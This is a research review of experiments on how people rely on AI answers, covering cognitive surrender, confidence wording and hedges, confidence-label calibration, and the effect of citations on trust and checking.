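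Study 3 provides better evidence that people were not thinking as hard as they could. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, so many of those in the other group who followed wrong answers could probably have caught them. Explaining this result doesn't require a third system of thought, and the result doesn't show that people lose control of their reasoning.

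Other researchers already use the term more broadly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of AI use in mathematics, calls a decline in what students retained "the behavioral signature of that surrender operating at population scale". But a student who carefully checks an AI's solution may also learn less than one who finds it herself.

Shaw and Nave are more cautious in some places, writing that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy where the AI is more accurate than the user. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

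### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the answer can also say so. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but Marcoccia and colleagues made it the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually answer incorrectly.

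In the first three experiments and Study 3, participants decided for each question whether to see the AI's answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in a search engine. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 were paid for accuracy.

| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
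|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The largest drop in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, was in Study 1b. Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the unpaid groups. Some people who said "I don't know" presumably gave very low ratings, but this can't account for much of the gap. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the others working without AI would have averaged only about 36.

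The unpaid participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so the drop in "I don't know" is not very surprising. Someone with no idea may as well enter the AI's suggestion. The fall in correct answers is more interesting, because it means some people took the AI's answer when they knew the right one or would have guessed it.

The unpaid groups with AI seem to have copied almost every answer it gave. From Study 1b on, the researchers used three recorded AI answers to each question, 18 in all. One described the turtle in *Momo* as green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Another described the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the accepted answer was "white". Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and these groups scored between 7% and 11%.

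### Paying for accuracy

Paid participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is better than even.

With the AI available, payment raised the share of correct answers by five to seven points in all three studies. It raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about six points in Studies 3 and 4, where each question came with a reminder of the payment, but hardly at all in Study 2, where participants were told about it only at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but none of the three studies supported this. The AI had a large effect with or without payment, while the effect of payment was modest even without the AI.

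As a result, paid participants lost more money with the AI. The percentages in Study 3 imply an average loss of about six cents a question, compared with about half a cent without it. Larger sums might have made more difference, as might the prospect of real harm, which none of these experiments included.

### Who resists wrong answers

Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject a faulty answer and solve the puzzle, as were people who enjoy thinking hard (a trait called need for cognition). People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a faulty answer. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of following it rather than rejecting it and answering correctly were more than four times as high.

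These traits probably work in different ways. A person who can solve the puzzle can compare the AI's answer with her own, much as a physician can check it against medical knowledge. Someone with low trust may simply be reluctant to accept AI answers, including right ones. People with higher trust did worse when the assistant was faulty but gained more from it when it was accurate, so low trust doesn't show that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people's experience with the assistant could have affected their ratings.

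Need for cognition may matter most before people see any advice. In Study 1, people who scored higher on this trait consulted the assistant less often, but those who did consult it were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers. In Study 2, trust predicted whether people followed the assistant, but need for cognition and intelligence did not.

### Making people answer first

If people often accept an answer because they haven't thought about the question, a program could make them think first. Designers call such features cognitive forcing functions. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which having to reason about a problem before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, though it often made the system harder to use. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants,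 on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. This was particularly true for people with a low need for cognition, who most need the help.

Answering first may also make people more reluctant to give up their own answer, and that reluctance was already strong in the datasets Berger and colleagues pooled. Requiring people to answer first could therefore reduce overreliance and increase underreliance without helping them tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

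*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found something similar when it tested changes to the advice itself. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated quantities from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with its answer left implicit. These features reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some settings, people became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have or not relying on it when they should have. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment doesn't show how answering first affected the results.

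Delaying access to AI might help because people work on the task themselves first, or simply because it slows them down. *Who Thinks First?* separates these explanations by comparing a tool that unlocks AI help as people work on the task with one that unlocks it after a similar wait, whether or not they have done any work.

Another option is to make people answer questions about the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

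People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group asked no questions, and doing both exercises didn't help further. Participants still found the question about changes more helpful. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the question about assumptions to less accurate reviews than no question. The study so gives little reason to think that either exercise works. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking also reviewed less accurately, so a thoughtful disposition doesn't always protect against AI errors.

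### Is it sensible to take the answer?

Accepting nearly every answer can be the best policy when a source is usually right, and participants in these experiments had no reason to suspect that researchers had arranged for the AI to fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what participants could reasonably expect. The researchers also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question. Someone used to these models would have good reason to trust an AI's answers about a film.

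This explains most of the results. A person who expects the AI to be right will say "I don't know" less often, feel more confident, and give up her own answer when she is unsure of it. If she can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, she will be equally confident after both. It also makes sense for her to skip even an easy check when a wrong answer would have no consequences for her, and to try harder when someone pays her, as Shaw and Nave's participants did.

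Paying people for right answers made them ask the AI for help less often. In Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants requested its answer for an average of 5.4 of the six questions, and paid participants for 4.9. In Study 3, the averages were 5.3 and 4.5. A belief that the AI knew more than they did doesn't explain the drop, since people who believed this should have wanted its help at least as much when a right answer earned money. Some participants apparently had doubts about the AI that they set aside when no money was at stake, though others may have felt that using it in a paid quiz was cheating.

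Telling participants how accurate the AI is on questions like these would help separate the explanations. People who were delegating sensibly should go back to "I don't know" once they learn that the AI is nearly always wrong. If participants keep copying its answers and remain confident in them, it can't be because they reasonably expect the answers to be right.

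## How people read expressed confidence and uncertainty

People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, especially when they have no better information (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, cited in Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*). Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. How sure a language model sounds could help people who know too little to notice a false claim, because anyone can understand "I'm not sure".

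### What the cue needs

Expressed confidence helps readers only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right and readers trust confident answers more than hesitant ones. Researchers call wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", a hedge.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It begins 50 of its answers with "I'm sure" and the other 50 with "I'm not sure". A reader accepts 40 of the "I'm sure" answers and 20 of the "I'm not sure" answers, or 60 in all.

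| Relation of wording to accuracy | Right answers among the 50 that begin "I'm sure" | Right answers accepted, out of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" marks the better answers | 45 | 46 | 14 |
| No relation | 35 | 42 | 18 |
| "I'm sure" marks the worse answers | 25 | 38 | 22 |

The reader behaves the same way in all three cases. Someone who ignored the wording and accepted 60% of the answers at random would accept 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones in each case. Relying on the wording therefore helps when confident answers are more often right, makes no difference when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and does harm when the model's wrong answers are worded most confidently.

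### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

The simplest way to find out how confident a model claims to be is to ask it for a number. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored the replies as follows:

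Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The only human who took the test, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and it was severely overconfident about the spatial puzzles and the books.

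A poor Brier score doesn't always mean poor calibration, because the score also depends on discrimination. A model that got 70% of the questions right and gave every answer a 70% chance of being correct would score 0.21 despite its perfect calibration.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six somewhat newer models, though their developers have since replaced the two discussed here. He asked each model 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, three times each, and required a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of at least 90. The scores averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a score of at least 90, and 95% of those were right, compared with 69% of the remaining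 26. A reader could use Fable 5's scores to help decide which answers to check, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied too little for that.

These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. Sánchez found that his automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". In a harder version of the task, where the models had to find the evidence among many irrelevant documents, 72% of all wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. Provisional regrading lowered that share, but only to about half.

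*Certainty robustness* (2026) also reports large differences between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to state higher confidence when they were right, whereas Llama 4 Scout was systematically overconfident about its wrong answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely likely to change its answer when someone flatly contradicted it, so its stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether it would keep an answer.

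Users could adjust for a model's overconfidence if they knew how often its confident answers had been right, but most don't know this. They also rarely ask the model for a numerical estimate of its confidence, and instead judge its confidence from the wording of the reply.

### What readers gather from ordinary explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers can tell how sure a model is from the wording of its explanations. Of the 301 participants, 122 rated answers accompanied by explanations that the models had written without being told how confident to sound.

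The table compares their ratings with the models' internal probabilities, using expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect, and AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The "matched" columns come from a second experiment.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers, default wording | ECE, readers, matched wording | AUC, model | AUC, readers, default wording | AUC, readers, matched wording |
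|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions.

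The choice of difficult questions may explain some of this overestimation, since it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% in a larger sample to 63% in the experiment. It can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% of the selected questions right and 51% of the full set.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than their probabilities warrant. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Models also write the explanation after the answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is an argument for it.

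### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. The other 179 participants rated the responses, giving the lowest ratings to "not sure" and the highest to "sure" for all three models.

Readers' ratings also rose with each increase in the length of the reply. The shortest replies, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", gave no reasons. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had a median of 64 to 115. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies without reasons.

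The researchers then estimated the effect of always matching a model's wording to its internal probability. They had assigned the wording at random, so it matched the probability in some answers by chance, and they kept only the ratings of those answers. For GPT-3.5, they kept answers worded "not sure" if the probability was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" if it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" if it was higher. As the table shows, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

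No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its probability, and the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results in the same data. Averaging over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5 gave an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65, a little over half of the improvement in the table. But participants who used a consistent system for some time might learn to rely on its wording more.

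Changing the wording sometimes changed the argument too. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it wasn't sure of answer A, one of its explanations ended with the claim that D was correct. Readers may have doubted such answers because the explanations were bad. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone and showed the rewrites to 81 new participants. Discrimination improved by a similar amount (AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69), so the tone itself seems to matter.

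Wording matched to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they didn't know the right answers, so it didn't help them choose correctly themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, in which numerical confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In both studies, people had to decide on the spot. Knowing which answer to doubt is more useful to someone who can look things up.

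### The same phrase from different models

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording alone affects whether people rely on an answer. Participants in a trivia game saw a question and only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look it up later, for zero points. The phrases were those that nine language models had produced most often.

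In one experiment, 50 participants played with a confident agent and a hesitant agent. Only the confident agent used phrases of certainty, and only the hesitant agent used hedges. Participants relied on 95.2% of replies with a phrase of certainty and 9.6% of replies with a hedge. They had no other information to judge the replies by, so these figures probably overstate how much wording matters when people can see the answer.

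Both agents also used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". Participants relied on these about half the time, but about five percentage points more often when the hesitant agent used them. They apparently judged each phrase against the agent's usual tone, so "pretty sure" suggested doubt when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain. People also adapt quickly to how a human speaker uses such words, according to Schuster and Degen, whom Zhou and colleagues cite. Developers therefore can't give a phrase a fixed meaning, because its meaning depends on how the model usually expresses itself.

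In another experiment, participants relied on hedged replies more often for college mathematics (14.6% of the time) than for law (7.3%). They may have assumed that computers are good at mathematics.

The AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whichever type of explanation they saw. The differences were small, 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

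### Hedges unrelated to accuracy

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in realistic answers that people could check. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023.

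One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

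| Group | Final answers matching the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with the AI without hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

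Even random hedges made people more accurate. The AI was wrong half the time, most people doubted it far too little, and participants could act on their doubts by searching. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People without AI searched for 93% of the questions and did best.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The percentages below are estimates of how often participants answered correctly.

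| Type of hedge | AI right, not hedged | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, not hedged | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedged wrong answers still misled people about half the time. People without AI were right 64.7% of the time on the same questions, so the hedges removed only part of the overreliance.

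Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, in line with marketing research on persuasive language, but the evidence for this is mixed. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than a first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

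The first-person group's advantage came partly from answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, this group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more careful with the rest. By contrast, Pennycook and colleagues found that stamping "False" on some news headlines made the unstamped ones seem more accurate.

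### Labels that mislead

Fregosi and colleagues varied whether an AI's confidence matched the quality of its advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

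On eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence labels were well calibrated, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, they were miscalibrated, with low confidence for right advice or high confidence for wrong advice. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with well-calibrated labels, but by only 2 points when the labels were miscalibrated.

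With miscalibrated labels, people more often gave up a right answer for confident wrong advice. They also rejected right advice when the AI was only slightly confident. People who started with a wrong answer and received right advice stayed wrong 0.54 times as often as they took the advice when it had high confidence, and 6.29 times as often when it had low confidence.

The confidence labels matched accuracy on eight puzzles and misled on seven, so they were almost useless overall, but participants still followed them. Participants rated the advice as slightly less useful when the label was miscalibrated (2.09 out of 4, compared with 2.21), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed the mismatch. Participants might instead have recognised some of the right and wrong answers from the puzzles themselves. The confidence level on the label had a much larger effect on the ratings,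 which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles with good labels may have been ones where advice would have helped more anyway. Right advice also helps people who start out mostly wrong more than wrong advice hurts them.

Vodrahalli and colleagues (cited in Fregosi and colleagues) found that making an AI look more confident than it should be can sometimes improve people's decisions. This is plausible when people underweight good advice, as they did in the datasets Berger and colleagues pooled. But exaggerated confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and would do more harm with a less accurate AI.

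### Marking words, claims or whole answers

A single hedge or confidence score covers the whole answer, but an answer can contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web.

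One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw red shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw a diagram of how the claims were related, with a separate uncertainty score for each argument for or against the main claim.

Shading words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was not significantly larger for right answers than for wrong ones, so there is no sign that the shading helped people tell them apart. One possible reason is that people took unshaded words to be reliable. A word's probability also depends on how predictable the phrasing is, which isn't the same as whether the claim is true. Highlighting did help people choose the right car in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had picked a case where the wrong figure had a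 low probability.

The diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for those without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant who saw the diagram explained that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The group with the diagram checked less even though they were less confident in their final answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25), perhaps because examining the diagram felt like a form of checking.

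None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how they measured uncertainty. The shading used word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used numbers the model generated to estimate its own uncertainty. Better estimates might have led to better decisions, but the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates. They note that models' estimates are often overconfident.

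### Why hedging everything fails

If a developer makes a model hedge every answer to reduce overreliance, readers may raise their threshold for accepting answers without getting better at telling right from wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the reader accepts 40% of answers that begin with "I'm not sure". If all 100 answers began that way, she would accept 12 wrong answers, fewer than in any row of the table there, but also only 28 of the 70 right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a similar finding, in which hedging reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy.

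Whether hedging improves people's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered it by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2. The AI was right half the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the effects stayed the same size with an AI that was right 90% of the time, first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that indiscriminate hedging becomes more harmful as models improve.

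The effect might not last, either. If people judge phrases against a model's usual tone, as in Zhou and colleagues' game, they may learn to treat a constant "I'm not sure" as a habit of speech and overlook it when it is a real warning.

Users also dislike hesitant systems. In Zhou and colleagues' game, 39.8% of participants wanted to work with the hesitant agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Kim and colleagues' participants gave more correct answers when the search engine hedged in the first person, but were less willing to use it (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

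## What citations do to trust and checking

A citation points readers to evidence outside the model, which they can open and compare with the answer, whereas a hedge gives them only the model's own account of how reliable the answer is. When a person names a source, doing so also affects listeners who never look it up, but this effect depends on conditions that a language model may not meet.

### Why a source informs people who don't check it

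Suppose a speaker tells an audience of 50 that a town's water is unsafe and names the laboratory report that says so. If each listener independently has a 5% chance of looking up the report, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 0.92

A speaker who invents a source would probably get caught, and whoever found out could tell others, so speakers who care about their reputation have good reason to name only real sources. Naming a source also makes a lie easier to expose, so even listeners who don't check can take the citation as a sign that the claim is true.

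Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, studied phrases such as "I saw it" and "Somebody told me". In three experiments, participants judged how much they believed statements with these phrases, and how responsible the speaker would be if a statement turned out to be false. The more they believed a statement, the more responsible they held the speaker, regardless of how likely the statement had seemed beforehand or which phrase came with it. This fits the idea that people believe speakers partly because speakers commit themselves to what they say, but a correlation between two judgements can't establish which influenced the other.

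Academics have long relied on references with little checking. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of 30 peer reviewers in which 77% didn't check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected an invented one. This matters less when an author would have to invent a reference deliberately, risking a career for little gain. But an author who uses a language model can submit an invented reference without knowing it.

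### When a model supplies the source

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader. If that reader has a 5% chance of looking up the source, a false citation has a 5% chance of being discovered instead of 92%. A user who discovers one has no easy way to warn the next user, and the model has no reputation of its own at stake. A reader who doesn't check therefore learns much less from the citation than the speaker's audience did.

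How much a reader learns from a model's citations depends on how often they support its claims. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the usual problem was that the source was real but didn't support the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements, and reports that up to 90% of medical answers lack full support, though an answer can be correct without it.

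Citations are also so common in some settings that their presence can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models about the news and told them to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Flash included at least one web address in 98.3% of its answers and GPT-5 in 97.8%. The lowest rate, for Gemini 3 Pro, was 84.7%.

### Relevant and random citations

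*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the mere presence of citations raises trust. Each of the 303 participants typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, had at most three sentences, and ended with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants could hover over a number to see its web address.

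For some participants, these addresses were Google's top results for the answer, and for others they were random addresses from earlier participants' questions. The researchers' program looked for the relevant pages after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even those pages weren't its sources.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

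Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their regression only weakly supports this. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. The standard errors are around 0.09, so an increase that small could be due to chance.

But participants could tell random citations from relevant ones only by using the mouse to check them, which they did for fewer than one in ten cited answers. For random citations to lower average trust by 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by almost three points. Checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, so much of the difference between random and relevant citations is probably chance. The bracketed numbers seem to have raised trust by about 0.4 points, since most participants saw nothing else of the citations.

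*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, similarly found that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search, even when the links were incorrect or invented. On average, people trusted AI search less than traditional search.

### Do people prefer answers with good citations?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and estimates

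Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Answers with more citations tended to score higher. For about 800 conversations, an automated judge compared each cited page with the claim it accompanied. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit lead in either kind, on the researchers' scale, raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal answer from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, possibly because users noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure.

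These results are correlations, so answers with more citations may have won because they were better in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" pages nearly supported the claim, but the model had inferred slightly more than the text said. A vote for an answer also doesn't mean the voter believed it. Still, if voters had regularly opened the links and cared what they found, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

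### Does checking lower trust?

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations reported lower trust. The researchers draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment can't show whether checking citations lowers trust, because participants chose which citations to check and rated the answer only afterwards. Some may have checked a source because they already doubted the answer, while others may have checked out of curiosity and lost trust when they found an irrelevant address. A strange answer may also have caused both the check and the low rating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign which citations each participant checks.

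Other results from the experiment don't settle the question. Participants who checked a random citation didn't trust the next few answers less, which suggests that seeing an irrelevant address did little to reduce trust. But the check revealed only an address, and participants checked only 193 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

### Sources that could correct the answer

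Citations may do more good when they lead to accurate information. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious AI that was right half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The linked pages were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. The researchers asked participants not to do their own searches.

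The last two columns of the table are calculated from the agreement rates. The final one is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
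| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones. Without either, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised d′, the signal-detection measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, from about −0.3 to 0.15, which is barely above chance.

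In the experiment, adding an explanation to the sources slightly lowered overall accuracy, but it would raise accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, accepting every answer would give higher accuracy than any of the four formats.

Explanations can also make errors harder to find when people have the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people the full source text, selected passages or a model's explanation to help them check data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations let people judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

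Sources also had a downside when the answer was wrong. Among people who saw no explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

### What happened when people clicked

Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one link 26% of the time when links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. They clicked about as often when Theta was right (27%) as when it was wrong (25%), so if they clicked because they doubted an answer, they doubted right answers about as often as wrong ones.

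This helps with the question that Ding and colleagues' data left open. People who clicked rated Theta's justification lower than people who didn't, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. If earlier doubts had caused the whole difference, it should have been about the same size in both cases, since people were no more likely to click on wrong answers than on right ones. So what people read after clicking probably lowered some of the ratings. The evidence is indirect because people chose when to click.

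When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the pages were mostly accurate. They may have skimmed, or opened a page that didn't address the exact question, so a click doesn't show that someone finished checking.

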